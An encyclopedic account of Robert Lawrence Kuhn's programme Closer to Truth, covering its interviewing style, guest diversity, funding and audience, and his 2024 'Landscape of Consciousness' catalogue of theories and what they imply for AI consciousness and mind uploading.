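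### How Kuhn asks questions

Kuhn tries to talk to guests as a colleague would and avoids what he calls "Philosophy 101". In *Closer to Truth & Philosophers*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kuhn (2020) says his favourite question is "What follows?" For example, if there are many universes, what does that imply about why this one permits life? He looks for hidden contradictions and for consequences that a guest may not have noticed. He wants each view to be coherent and, if possible, fresh, but he need not share it.

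The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian website, held Kuhn up as a model of how to question a Christian philosopher and listen to the answers, though he does not share the site's faith. The same article quotes him on God: "To me, honestly, nothing makes sense!" He finds that the arguments on both sides end in circles or regresses.

His account of the programme's purpose has changed. In the Caltech announcement he said he wanted to raise scientific literacy and improve critical thinking. At the launch he had described the series as "feel and flavor more than fact and logic", which fits poorly with the emphasis on analytic philosophy in his post twenty years later. More recently, in Beauty at Work's *Yearning for Understanding with Dr. Robert Lawrence Kuhn (Part 2 of 2)*, he said that he had learned to understand the questions and liked to "luxuriate" in them. He admitted that his wife,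 who has never cared about such matters, was as close to the answers as he was after sixty years.

Kuhn also told the podcast about a woman in Bakersfield, California, whose husband and five sons thought her mad for wondering about the universe and life after death. She now watched the programme with a grandson who had begun asking the same questions. When media professionals ask Kuhn which demographic he wants to reach, he says she is the viewer he wants and that no market research would find her.

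### Guests, religion and parapsychology

Kuhn asked philosophers for suggestions in a Daily Nous post, and some readers answered with criticism. One wrote that the show was "very… white". Another saw a "fame bias" towards established names. A third estimated that guests from Christianity, Judaism and Islam outnumbered Hindus and Buddhists by ten or fifteen to one. Others defended the programme. One asked why a guest's background should matter to questions about consciousness or free will, and another pointed out that hardly anyone outside philosophy would recognise most of the established names.

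These website comments carry less weight than a careful review, but Kuhn's own list in the post supports some of them. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 130 people on it are women, and only a handful are scholars of Islam, Buddhism or Hinduism, such as Seyyed Hossein Nasr and the Buddhist nun Venerable Yifa.

Kuhn conceded the point about non-Western philosophy of religion ("you are right!") and announced a scheme to find younger philosophers, with priority for underrepresented groups. He declined to cover political and social philosophy, which one reader had said was missing. The programme then joined the Global Philosophy of Religion Project at the University of Birmingham, which Yujin Nagasawa had built, and made a series on Eastern traditions, mainly Hinduism and Buddhism. The criticism had some effect, although Kuhn also says that a rise in viewers from India and the Muslim world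 during the pandemic made him see the gap.

Kuhn has explained the show's large number of Christian guests partly by geography and partly by the quality of their work. Christian philosophers such as Alvin Plantinga, Richard Swinburne and Peter van Inwagen write about God with the tools of analytic philosophy, and he was "transfixed" by them but not converted. When his mother once asked why he had so many Christians and so few Jews, he told her there were plenty of Jews, but they were the atheist physicists.

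Viewers disagree about whether Kuhn is an atheist or a theist. He says one commenter on a YouTube video accused him of being a closet atheist, and about thirty comments later another accused him of being a closet theist. He enjoys this story, and it is some evidence that his interviews are fair, but it doesn't show whether he invites the right people.

The choice of guests matters most for parapsychology, the study of claimed powers such as telepathy. CUNY TV's *Can ESP Affect Our Lives?* lists the guests on the early panel as the parapsychologists Dean Radin and Charles Tart; Schlitz, who has also done research in the field; Trefil; and the neuropsychologist Barry Beyerstein, a well-known sceptic. Most scientists doubt that such powers exist, so a panel on which three of the five guests had worked in parapsychology could easily have given viewers the wrong idea of scientific opinion. Radin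 and Tart also sat on the panel about the soul, according to CUNY TV's *Can Science Seek the Soul?*, and Tart returned in a filmed episode on consciousness. A later episode, listed in CUNY TV's *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2015), included both the alternative-medicine writer Deepak Chopra and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Kuhn says he approaches the subject with a very critical eye and an open mind. He hears complaints that he has too few mystics on the programme and ought to try psychedelics. He answers that he would not trust a mystical experience even if he had one, and points out that when he presses a finger to his eye, he sees a black spot that isn't there.

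Reviewers outside philosophy have mostly been kind. A reviewer in HuffPost called Kuhn's approach "impartial, well researched, and objective". Shermer called the 2003 programmes "a terrific series". His praise carries some weight because he debunks paranormal claims for a living, but he had appeared in two of the programmes.

### Who pays for it

Kuhn likes to say that *Closer to Truth* is his profession and that he took up investment banking on the side to fund his "habit". The Kuhn Foundation, which he chairs, has funded and produced the series from the start. It has also put on classical concerts and made a film about the Armenian-Soviet composer Aram Khachaturian.

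Other money has come from two charities that the investor John Templeton created, largely to support work on science and religion. The John Templeton Foundation gave a grant to rebuild the website and put the interviews on new platforms, in the hope that the programme could eventually support itself. Kuhn's foundation went on paying for new episodes. Templeton Religion Trust's *Closer to Truth* records that the second charity gave $200,000 towards general costs in 2018–19, and its *Closer To Truth (TV and Web)* records the same sum for 2020–21. The first of these grants was for content "aligned with" the trust's mission, which is a reason to look carefully at how the programme treats religion. But the grants did not create Kuhn's interest in religion, since theologians were already among his guests in 1999.

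In February 2026 The Wire China reported that Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, had directed $150,000 in 2017 and $500,000 in 2018 to a charity that Kuhn used to fund the programme. Kuhn said that this was under two per cent of the programme's total funding and that he took no personal pay from it. He also said that after Epstein's arrest in 2019 he moved the money from the one project it was meant for to general overheads. Asked why he had kept up the connection as allegations mounted, he called it "a legitimate question" and said he had been focused on raising money and impressed by the scientists Epstein knew.

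If Kuhn's percentage is right, the programme has had more than $32 million in funding, and the two Templeton Religion Trust grants make up little more than one per cent of it.

### Audience and output

The programme publishes its own audience figures, and no independent count is available. The December 2021 figures come from *About Closer to Truth*, a page on Kuhn's website, and the September 2026 figures come from Closer To Truth.

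| The programme's own figures | December 2021 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Television episodes since 2000 | 300 | more than 350 |
| Videos | about 4,000 | more than 5,000 |
| YouTube subscribers | more than 400,000 | more than 700,000 |

In 2021 the channel was gaining 10,000 to 15,000 subscribers a month, according to *Dr. Robert Lawrence Kuhn*, his biography on the same website. The totals in the table imply an average of about 5,000 a month since then, so growth has slowed since the pandemic. In the year to December 2021, viewers watched for 207 million minutes over 24 million views, an average of less than nine minutes a view, which is about the length of one interview or a third of an episode. About 60 per cent of the channel's audience was outside the United States.

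According to some of its publicity, the programme has been on the air continuously since 2000. The Kuhn Foundation is more exact and dates the unbroken run from 2008. The episode count fits this, since the 43 studio programmes and the 257 filmed episodes that Kuhn reported in 2021 add up to 300.

About 200 American public television stations carried the series in 2021. In April 2026 Kuhn told the host of BatGap, an online interview series on spirituality, that Closer to Truth was finishing its 26th season on PBS stations. Getzels's company, Getzels Gordon Productions, produced the programme from 2006 until 2026, and he is now producer/director emeritus. The Kuhn Foundation is still responsible for production and broadcast, and the programme's current team page lists no new production company.

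## Classifying theories of consciousness and asking about AI

Kuhn's most substantial academic work is *A landscape of consciousness*, which the journal Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology published in 2024. About a third of his television programme, *Closer to Truth*, deals with the brain and mind, and he drew on those interviews for the article, which runs to 142 double-column pages and about 175,000 words. Kuhn classifies theories of what consciousness is, then asks what each kind would mean for life after death, the meaning of life and artificial intelligence (AI).

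The journal had invited Kuhn to write about consciousness in general. He says that his first draft covered scientific, philosophical and religious theories, and that an anonymous reviewer advised him to cut the philosophical and religious ones because they would not much interest the journal's readers. Kuhn agreed about the readers but refused to cut anything, and offered to take the article elsewhere. The journal published it in full. The reviewer had made helpful suggestions about the scientific theories, but peer review is probably weak evidence of the quality of the other entries.

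### What a theory of consciousness has to explain

The word "consciousness" has several meanings. It can mean being awake, or being aware of something, such as a road sign, so that one can remember and mention it. Scientists can study both by watching what people do. Kuhn concentrates instead on phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as the smell of garlic cooking in olive oil. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia.

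A story by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why conscious experiences are hard to explain. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she walks out and sees red for the first time, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she does, the physical facts were not all the facts. Physicalists have several replies, and Jackson himself no longer accepts the argument. But a theory of consciousness still has to explain either what Mary was missing or why she only seemed to be missing something.

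Kuhn adds his own requirement that a complete theory identify something that simply is consciousness, as the Morning Star is Venus, so that removing one removes the other. In 2024 he exempted theories that treat consciousness as fundamental, but in the New Scientist article *What 350 different theories of consciousness reveal about reality*, Kuhn (2025) applied the requirement to every theory. It is hard to meet because a brain scan can show that some activity accompanies an experience, but the activity might be the experience, cause it, or share a cause with it.

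### Ten categories

Kuhn sorts the theories into ten categories and places the first eight roughly in order from the most physical to the least:

- **Materialism:** consciousness is entirely physical, and physical science can in principle explain it fully.
- **Non-reductive physicalism:** the brain produces all mental states, but physical laws cannot fully explain them.
- **Quantum theories:** consciousness depends on quantum processes beyond those at work in all matter.
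- **Integrated information theory:** consciousness is a kind of causal structure that some physical systems have.
- **Panpsychism:** the basic constituents of matter already have some trace of experience.
- **Monism:** mind and matter are both forms of one underlying reality.
- **Dualism:** mind and matter are two different kinds of thing.
- **Idealism:** mind is fundamental, and the physical world derives from it.

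Two more categories come after the line. "Anomalous and altered states" covers theories based on parapsychology, near-death experiences, meditation and psychedelic drugs. "Challenge theories" are mostly arguments that the problem may be unsolvable.

Materialism is by far the largest category. It includes the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed. According to the theory, many unconscious processes run in the brain at once and compete for access to a system that broadcasts information from the winning process to the rest of the brain, where memory, speech and planning can use it. They hold that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it in this way.

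Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has its own category. Tononi starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that the system as a whole must have causal power over its own past and future states that its parts do not have separately. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures how much of that power the system would lose if divided, and according to the theory, a system with none has no experience.

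Panpsychists don't have to explain how experience arises from matter that has none, but they must explain how countless tiny experiences add up to one mind, which philosophers call the combination problem. Dualists must explain how something non-physical can move a physical arm. Swinburne, one of the Christian philosophers Kuhn admires, is a dualist who believes that each person has a soul.

Kuhn describes each theory mostly in its supporters' words and does not rank them. He warns that a long entry does not mean a theory is strong. He admits that the line is a "toy-model", that his classification is arbitrary and that a realistic map would need at least three dimensions.

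### From 225 theories to 500

In *Seeing the consciousness forest for the trees*, a review for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Gómez-Marín (2024) puts the number of theories in the 2024 article at about 225. By October 2025 Kuhn had more than 350, almost half of them materialist. Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness*, the website that grew out of the article, had about 500 in August 2026, about 450 of them with their own pages. The website has eleven categories, one more than the article. The added category appears to be phenomenology, the study of first-person experience.

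Some of the 275 theories added in two years are probably historical, since the website has entries on Locke, Hume, Leibniz and Freud. Some people have more than one entry. William James appears under both monism and altered states, and Searle and Dennett each have two entries under materialism. Some entries are not theories. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle has one, although Closer To Truth explains that he thought it a mistake to ask for such a theory. A stricter count gives a much smaller number. Scientific American's *Your guide to 29 wildly different theories of consciousness* draws on a survey of articles in English or Italian that proposed theoretical models between 2007 and 2017.

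### From a theory to a verdict on AI

Kuhn's main claim about AI is that nobody can say whether a machine could be conscious without assuming some theory of consciousness. He therefore supposes each category in turn to be true and asks what follows. He sets no time limit and considers what is possible in principle rather than with present technology. He applies the same method to virtual immortality. His answers, which he calls tentative, come from the 2024 article:

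| If this is true | Could AI be conscious? | Could a person survive as an uploaded mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Yes | Yes |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Likely | Likely |
| Quantum theories | Yes | Probably |
| Integrated information theory | Uncertain | Open question |
| Panpsychism | Probably | Probably |
| Monism | Likely for some | Likely for some |
| Dualism | Mostly no | Mostly no |
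| Idealism | Likely | Likely |
| Anomalous and altered states | Possibly | Not needed |

The last answer is "not needed" because most theories in that category already promise life after death.

Under materialism, the physical workings of the brain produce consciousness, so someone could in principle build a conscious artefact with the same workings. Some materialists think consciousness requires a living body. Kuhn answers that engineers would then have to create the body, or artificial life, first. In New Scientist he called AI consciousness "inevitable" if materialism is true.

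That is too strong. Materialism may imply that a suitable artefact would be conscious, but not that anyone will build one or that a computer program would be enough. An artificial organism would satisfy Kuhn, but most people who ask about AI consciousness mean programs running on chips.

Verdicts on whole categories also do not show disagreements within them. Kuhn rates AI consciousness as likely under idealism, for example, but the idealist philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, whom he quotes, calls it "a fantasy".

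### One robot under four theories

A hypothetical household robot talks about its hopes and complains when someone damages it. A program running on ordinary digital chips controls the robot and contains a global workspace like the one Baars described in the brain.

On a computational theory, the robot could well be conscious. Computational functionalists think that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. On their view, the robot is conscious if global workspace theory is right about which computations those are. Kuhn cites a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who took such features from scientific theories and checked whether AI systems had them. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious barrier to building one that was. Kuhn points out that they adopted computational functionalism as a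 working hypothesis for practical reasons, and that many theories in his catalogue conflict with it. Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness* page still features the report, although AI systems have changed greatly since 2023.

Supporters of integrated information theory would say that the same robot feels nothing, because consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring and not on its program. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who works on the theory with Tononi, notes that a neuron sends its signals to tens of thousands of others, while a transistor passes electrons to a handful. He concludes that digital computers have negligible integrated information and will never be sentient, however intelligent they become. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer.

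Kuhn nevertheless marks this category "uncertain" because he is asking whether any technology could ever control the structure the theory requires. His answer is compatible with Koch's. A second robot that behaved identically but had more brain-like hardware might be conscious.

If panpsychism is true, the particles in the household robot's chips already have traces of experience, but so do the particles in a brick. The robot has a mind of its own only if those traces combine into one. Kuhn reasons that such combinations must follow regularities and that engineers might learn to use them, so he thinks conscious AI is probable eventually. But this robot's designers arranged its chips to run a program, and nobody knows whether that arrangement also combines experiences.

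If dualism is true, the robot probably has no mind, because it lacks the necessary non-physical part, which engineers cannot make. Kuhn allows an exception for emergent dualism, the view that laws of nature produce a soul wherever matter reaches the right kind of complexity. Such laws might apply to machines. Swinburne told him that such a law was not implausible, but that it could not determine which conscious being would come into existence.

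The robot behaves identically in all four cases, so asking it about its feelings would not distinguish them. Kuhn accepts that science could never tell real awareness from apparent awareness in a sufficiently advanced machine. He still thinks the question matters, because a conscious machine might have moral rights. He also suggests that a universe colonised by robots without experience would be worth less than one colonised by conscious robots.

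### What his guests think, and what he thinks

In the article, Kuhn often quotes other people's views on AI. Searle told him that an artificial machine could be conscious if it reproduced the brain's power to cause consciousness, much as an artificial heart pumps blood. But Searle thought a computer simulation of a brain would be no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks saw no reason why a silicon machine couldn't be conscious, partly because he thought we exaggerate how special our own feelings are. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected to accept machines' claims to be conscious, joking that they would get mad at him if he didn't.

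Kuhn recorded most of these interviews between 2007 and 2016, before the current language models existed, and at least one guest has since changed his mind. In 2012 Koch told Kuhn that a software copy of the brain's wiring, at the right level of detail, would be conscious, which Koch now denies. Kuhn says little about how language models work. He thinks progress in AI language would make machine consciousness more likely if language were part of the essence of consciousness, but that language alone is certainly not enough.

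At the end of the article, Kuhn reluctantly gives his own hunch, "something of a Dualism-Idealism mashup". He ranks some form of quantum consciousness second and, oddly, a version of the view that consciousness is an illusion third. It is unclear from this hunch whether he expects AI to be conscious, because he thinks dualism mostly rules out conscious machines and idealism makes them likely.

### Uploading a mind

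Virtual immortality is harder to achieve than AI consciousness because engineers would have to reproduce one particular mind. Kuhn says they might need to copy about 86 billion neurons, 500 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and 50 billion proteins in each neuron, among other things. He doubts that this will be possible for centuries, if not millennia.

His deeper objection would apply even to a perfect copy. If someone can copy him once, they can copy him five times, and every copy will insist that he is Robert Kuhn. Kuhn considers whether his awareness might spread across all six bodies, move between them or vanish. He thinks he would most likely notice no change and that the copies would be like identical twins, who begin to differ immediately. If someone then destroyed the original, his own experience would almost certainly end, even if the copies still claimed to be him.

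This argument does not fit his table, where he says yes to virtual immortality under materialism. Many materialists believe that consciousness depends on local physical patterns, and the twins are what one would expect if that is true. Kuhn can hold to both the argument and his answer in the table only if a copy counts as the same person. Some philosophers think it does, because they believe a person survives wherever the right mental pattern continues. The philosopher Susan Schneider disagrees, and Kuhn quotes her calling an uploaded mind "an unwitting imposter". He calls the idea a "pipedream" and wonders whether this commits him to dualism, but says he is not confident.

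His position has hardly changed. He adapted parts of the 2024 discussion from an article he wrote for *Skeptic* in 2016, and the current *Virtual Immortality* page on the Closer To Truth website still includes the words "I'm skeptical". He has become slightly more open to quantum theories. In his earlier essay *Virtual Immortality*, he dismissed one obstacle as "deemed not relevant", but in the matching 2024 passage, which is about quantum indeterminacy, he wrote "probably not relevant". He also says he had utterly dismissed quantum theories of consciousness before he wrote the long article.

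Kuhn has since published two shorter articles for specialists. *What a "Landscape of Consciousness" Means for Neurology and Neuroscience* appeared online in Current Neurology and Neuroscience Reports in December 2025, as part of the 2026 volume. In it he suggests that the variety of theories could help researchers and doctors think about disorders of consciousness. The other article, published in the Journal of Consciousness Studies in 2026, deals with AI, virtual immortality, free will and life after death. Some references call it *Theories on the landscape—an orthogonal approach*, while others give a longer title that begins *The Landscape of Consciousness* and lists the topics. The shorter title is probably right, because it is listed with page numbers and a matching DOI. Kuhn also discussed the project in 2026 on *Within Reason*, the philosopher Alex O'Connor's podcast.

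### Praise and criticism

Àlex Gómez-Marín, a physicist and neuroscientist in Alicante, wrote the most enthusiastic review. He praised Kuhn for describing each position faithfully "without the urge to adjudicate" and for breaking what Gómez-Marín considers a materialist monopoly. He accepts that most of the theories have no mathematical form and that nobody can test them, but thinks it is too early to shorten the list. He is not an independent judge, because he drew the article's main graphic, suggested theories for it and later helped create the website. He also directs the Pari Center in Italy, which has held three events with Kuhn since January 2024.

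Mudrik and her co-authors (2025) compared five leading scientific theories and cited Kuhn's article among several reviews that cover the theories they left out. This is modest evidence that consciousness scientists treat it as a work of reference.

A more serious worry is that a neutral list makes weak theories look as respectable as strong ones. Some paranormal researchers have used the article to make their work look respectable. The Division of Perceptual Studies, which investigates reports of past lives and near-death experiences, publicised its place in the article with the University of Virginia's *DOPS Research Impacts How We Think About Consciousness* (2024). In the Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Breaking the Boundaries of the Brain* (2024), a writer who claims to have witnessed telepathy refers readers to Kuhn for theories in which consciousness is not confined to the brain. Kuhn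 said he was not judging the theories, so he is only partly to blame. But he could have stated, without ranking the theories, what evidence would count against each, which would have given readers a better idea of which ones scientists can test.

Other researchers do try to choose between theories. *Insights in consciousness research, volume II*, a journal editorial, describes two methods. In one, supporters of rival theories design experiments together to test their different predictions. In the other, researchers set criteria for a good theory and assess each theory against them. The first method would exclude much of Kuhn's catalogue, because many of its theories make no experimentally testable predictions.

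The number of theories has also drawn criticism. The physicist Rob Sheldon told Mind Matters, a news site published by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, that 350 theories show that the problem "is not well-defined". Kuhn defines the problem as phenomenal consciousness but includes theories that deal with something else, so Sheldon's criticism of the list has some merit. The artist and philosopher Mariusz Stanowski objected that an early version was a collection and not a synthesis. Kuhn printed the objection and replied that he claimed only that the basic elements of the true theory would fit somewhere in his scheme, not that the theory was already on the list.

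Kuhn orders theories along a single line, which works poorly when they answer different questions. Baars and Dehaene describe what the brain does when information becomes conscious, while a panpsychist describes what matter is like everywhere. Someone could accept both accounts, yet Kuhn places them far apart. Niikawa (2020), in *A Map of Consciousness Studies*, avoids this problem by sorting the field by five kinds of question: how to define consciousness, what experience is like, how we can know about consciousness, what it is and what value it has.

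The website partly corrects this fault with interactive charts that compare theories on several features, including complexity and the physical scale at which consciousness is supposed to arise. Önduygu describes the charts' design on the page *Landscape of Consciousness*. Two of his collaborators obtained the scores for these features from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, so the charts depend on an AI system's assessment of the theories.
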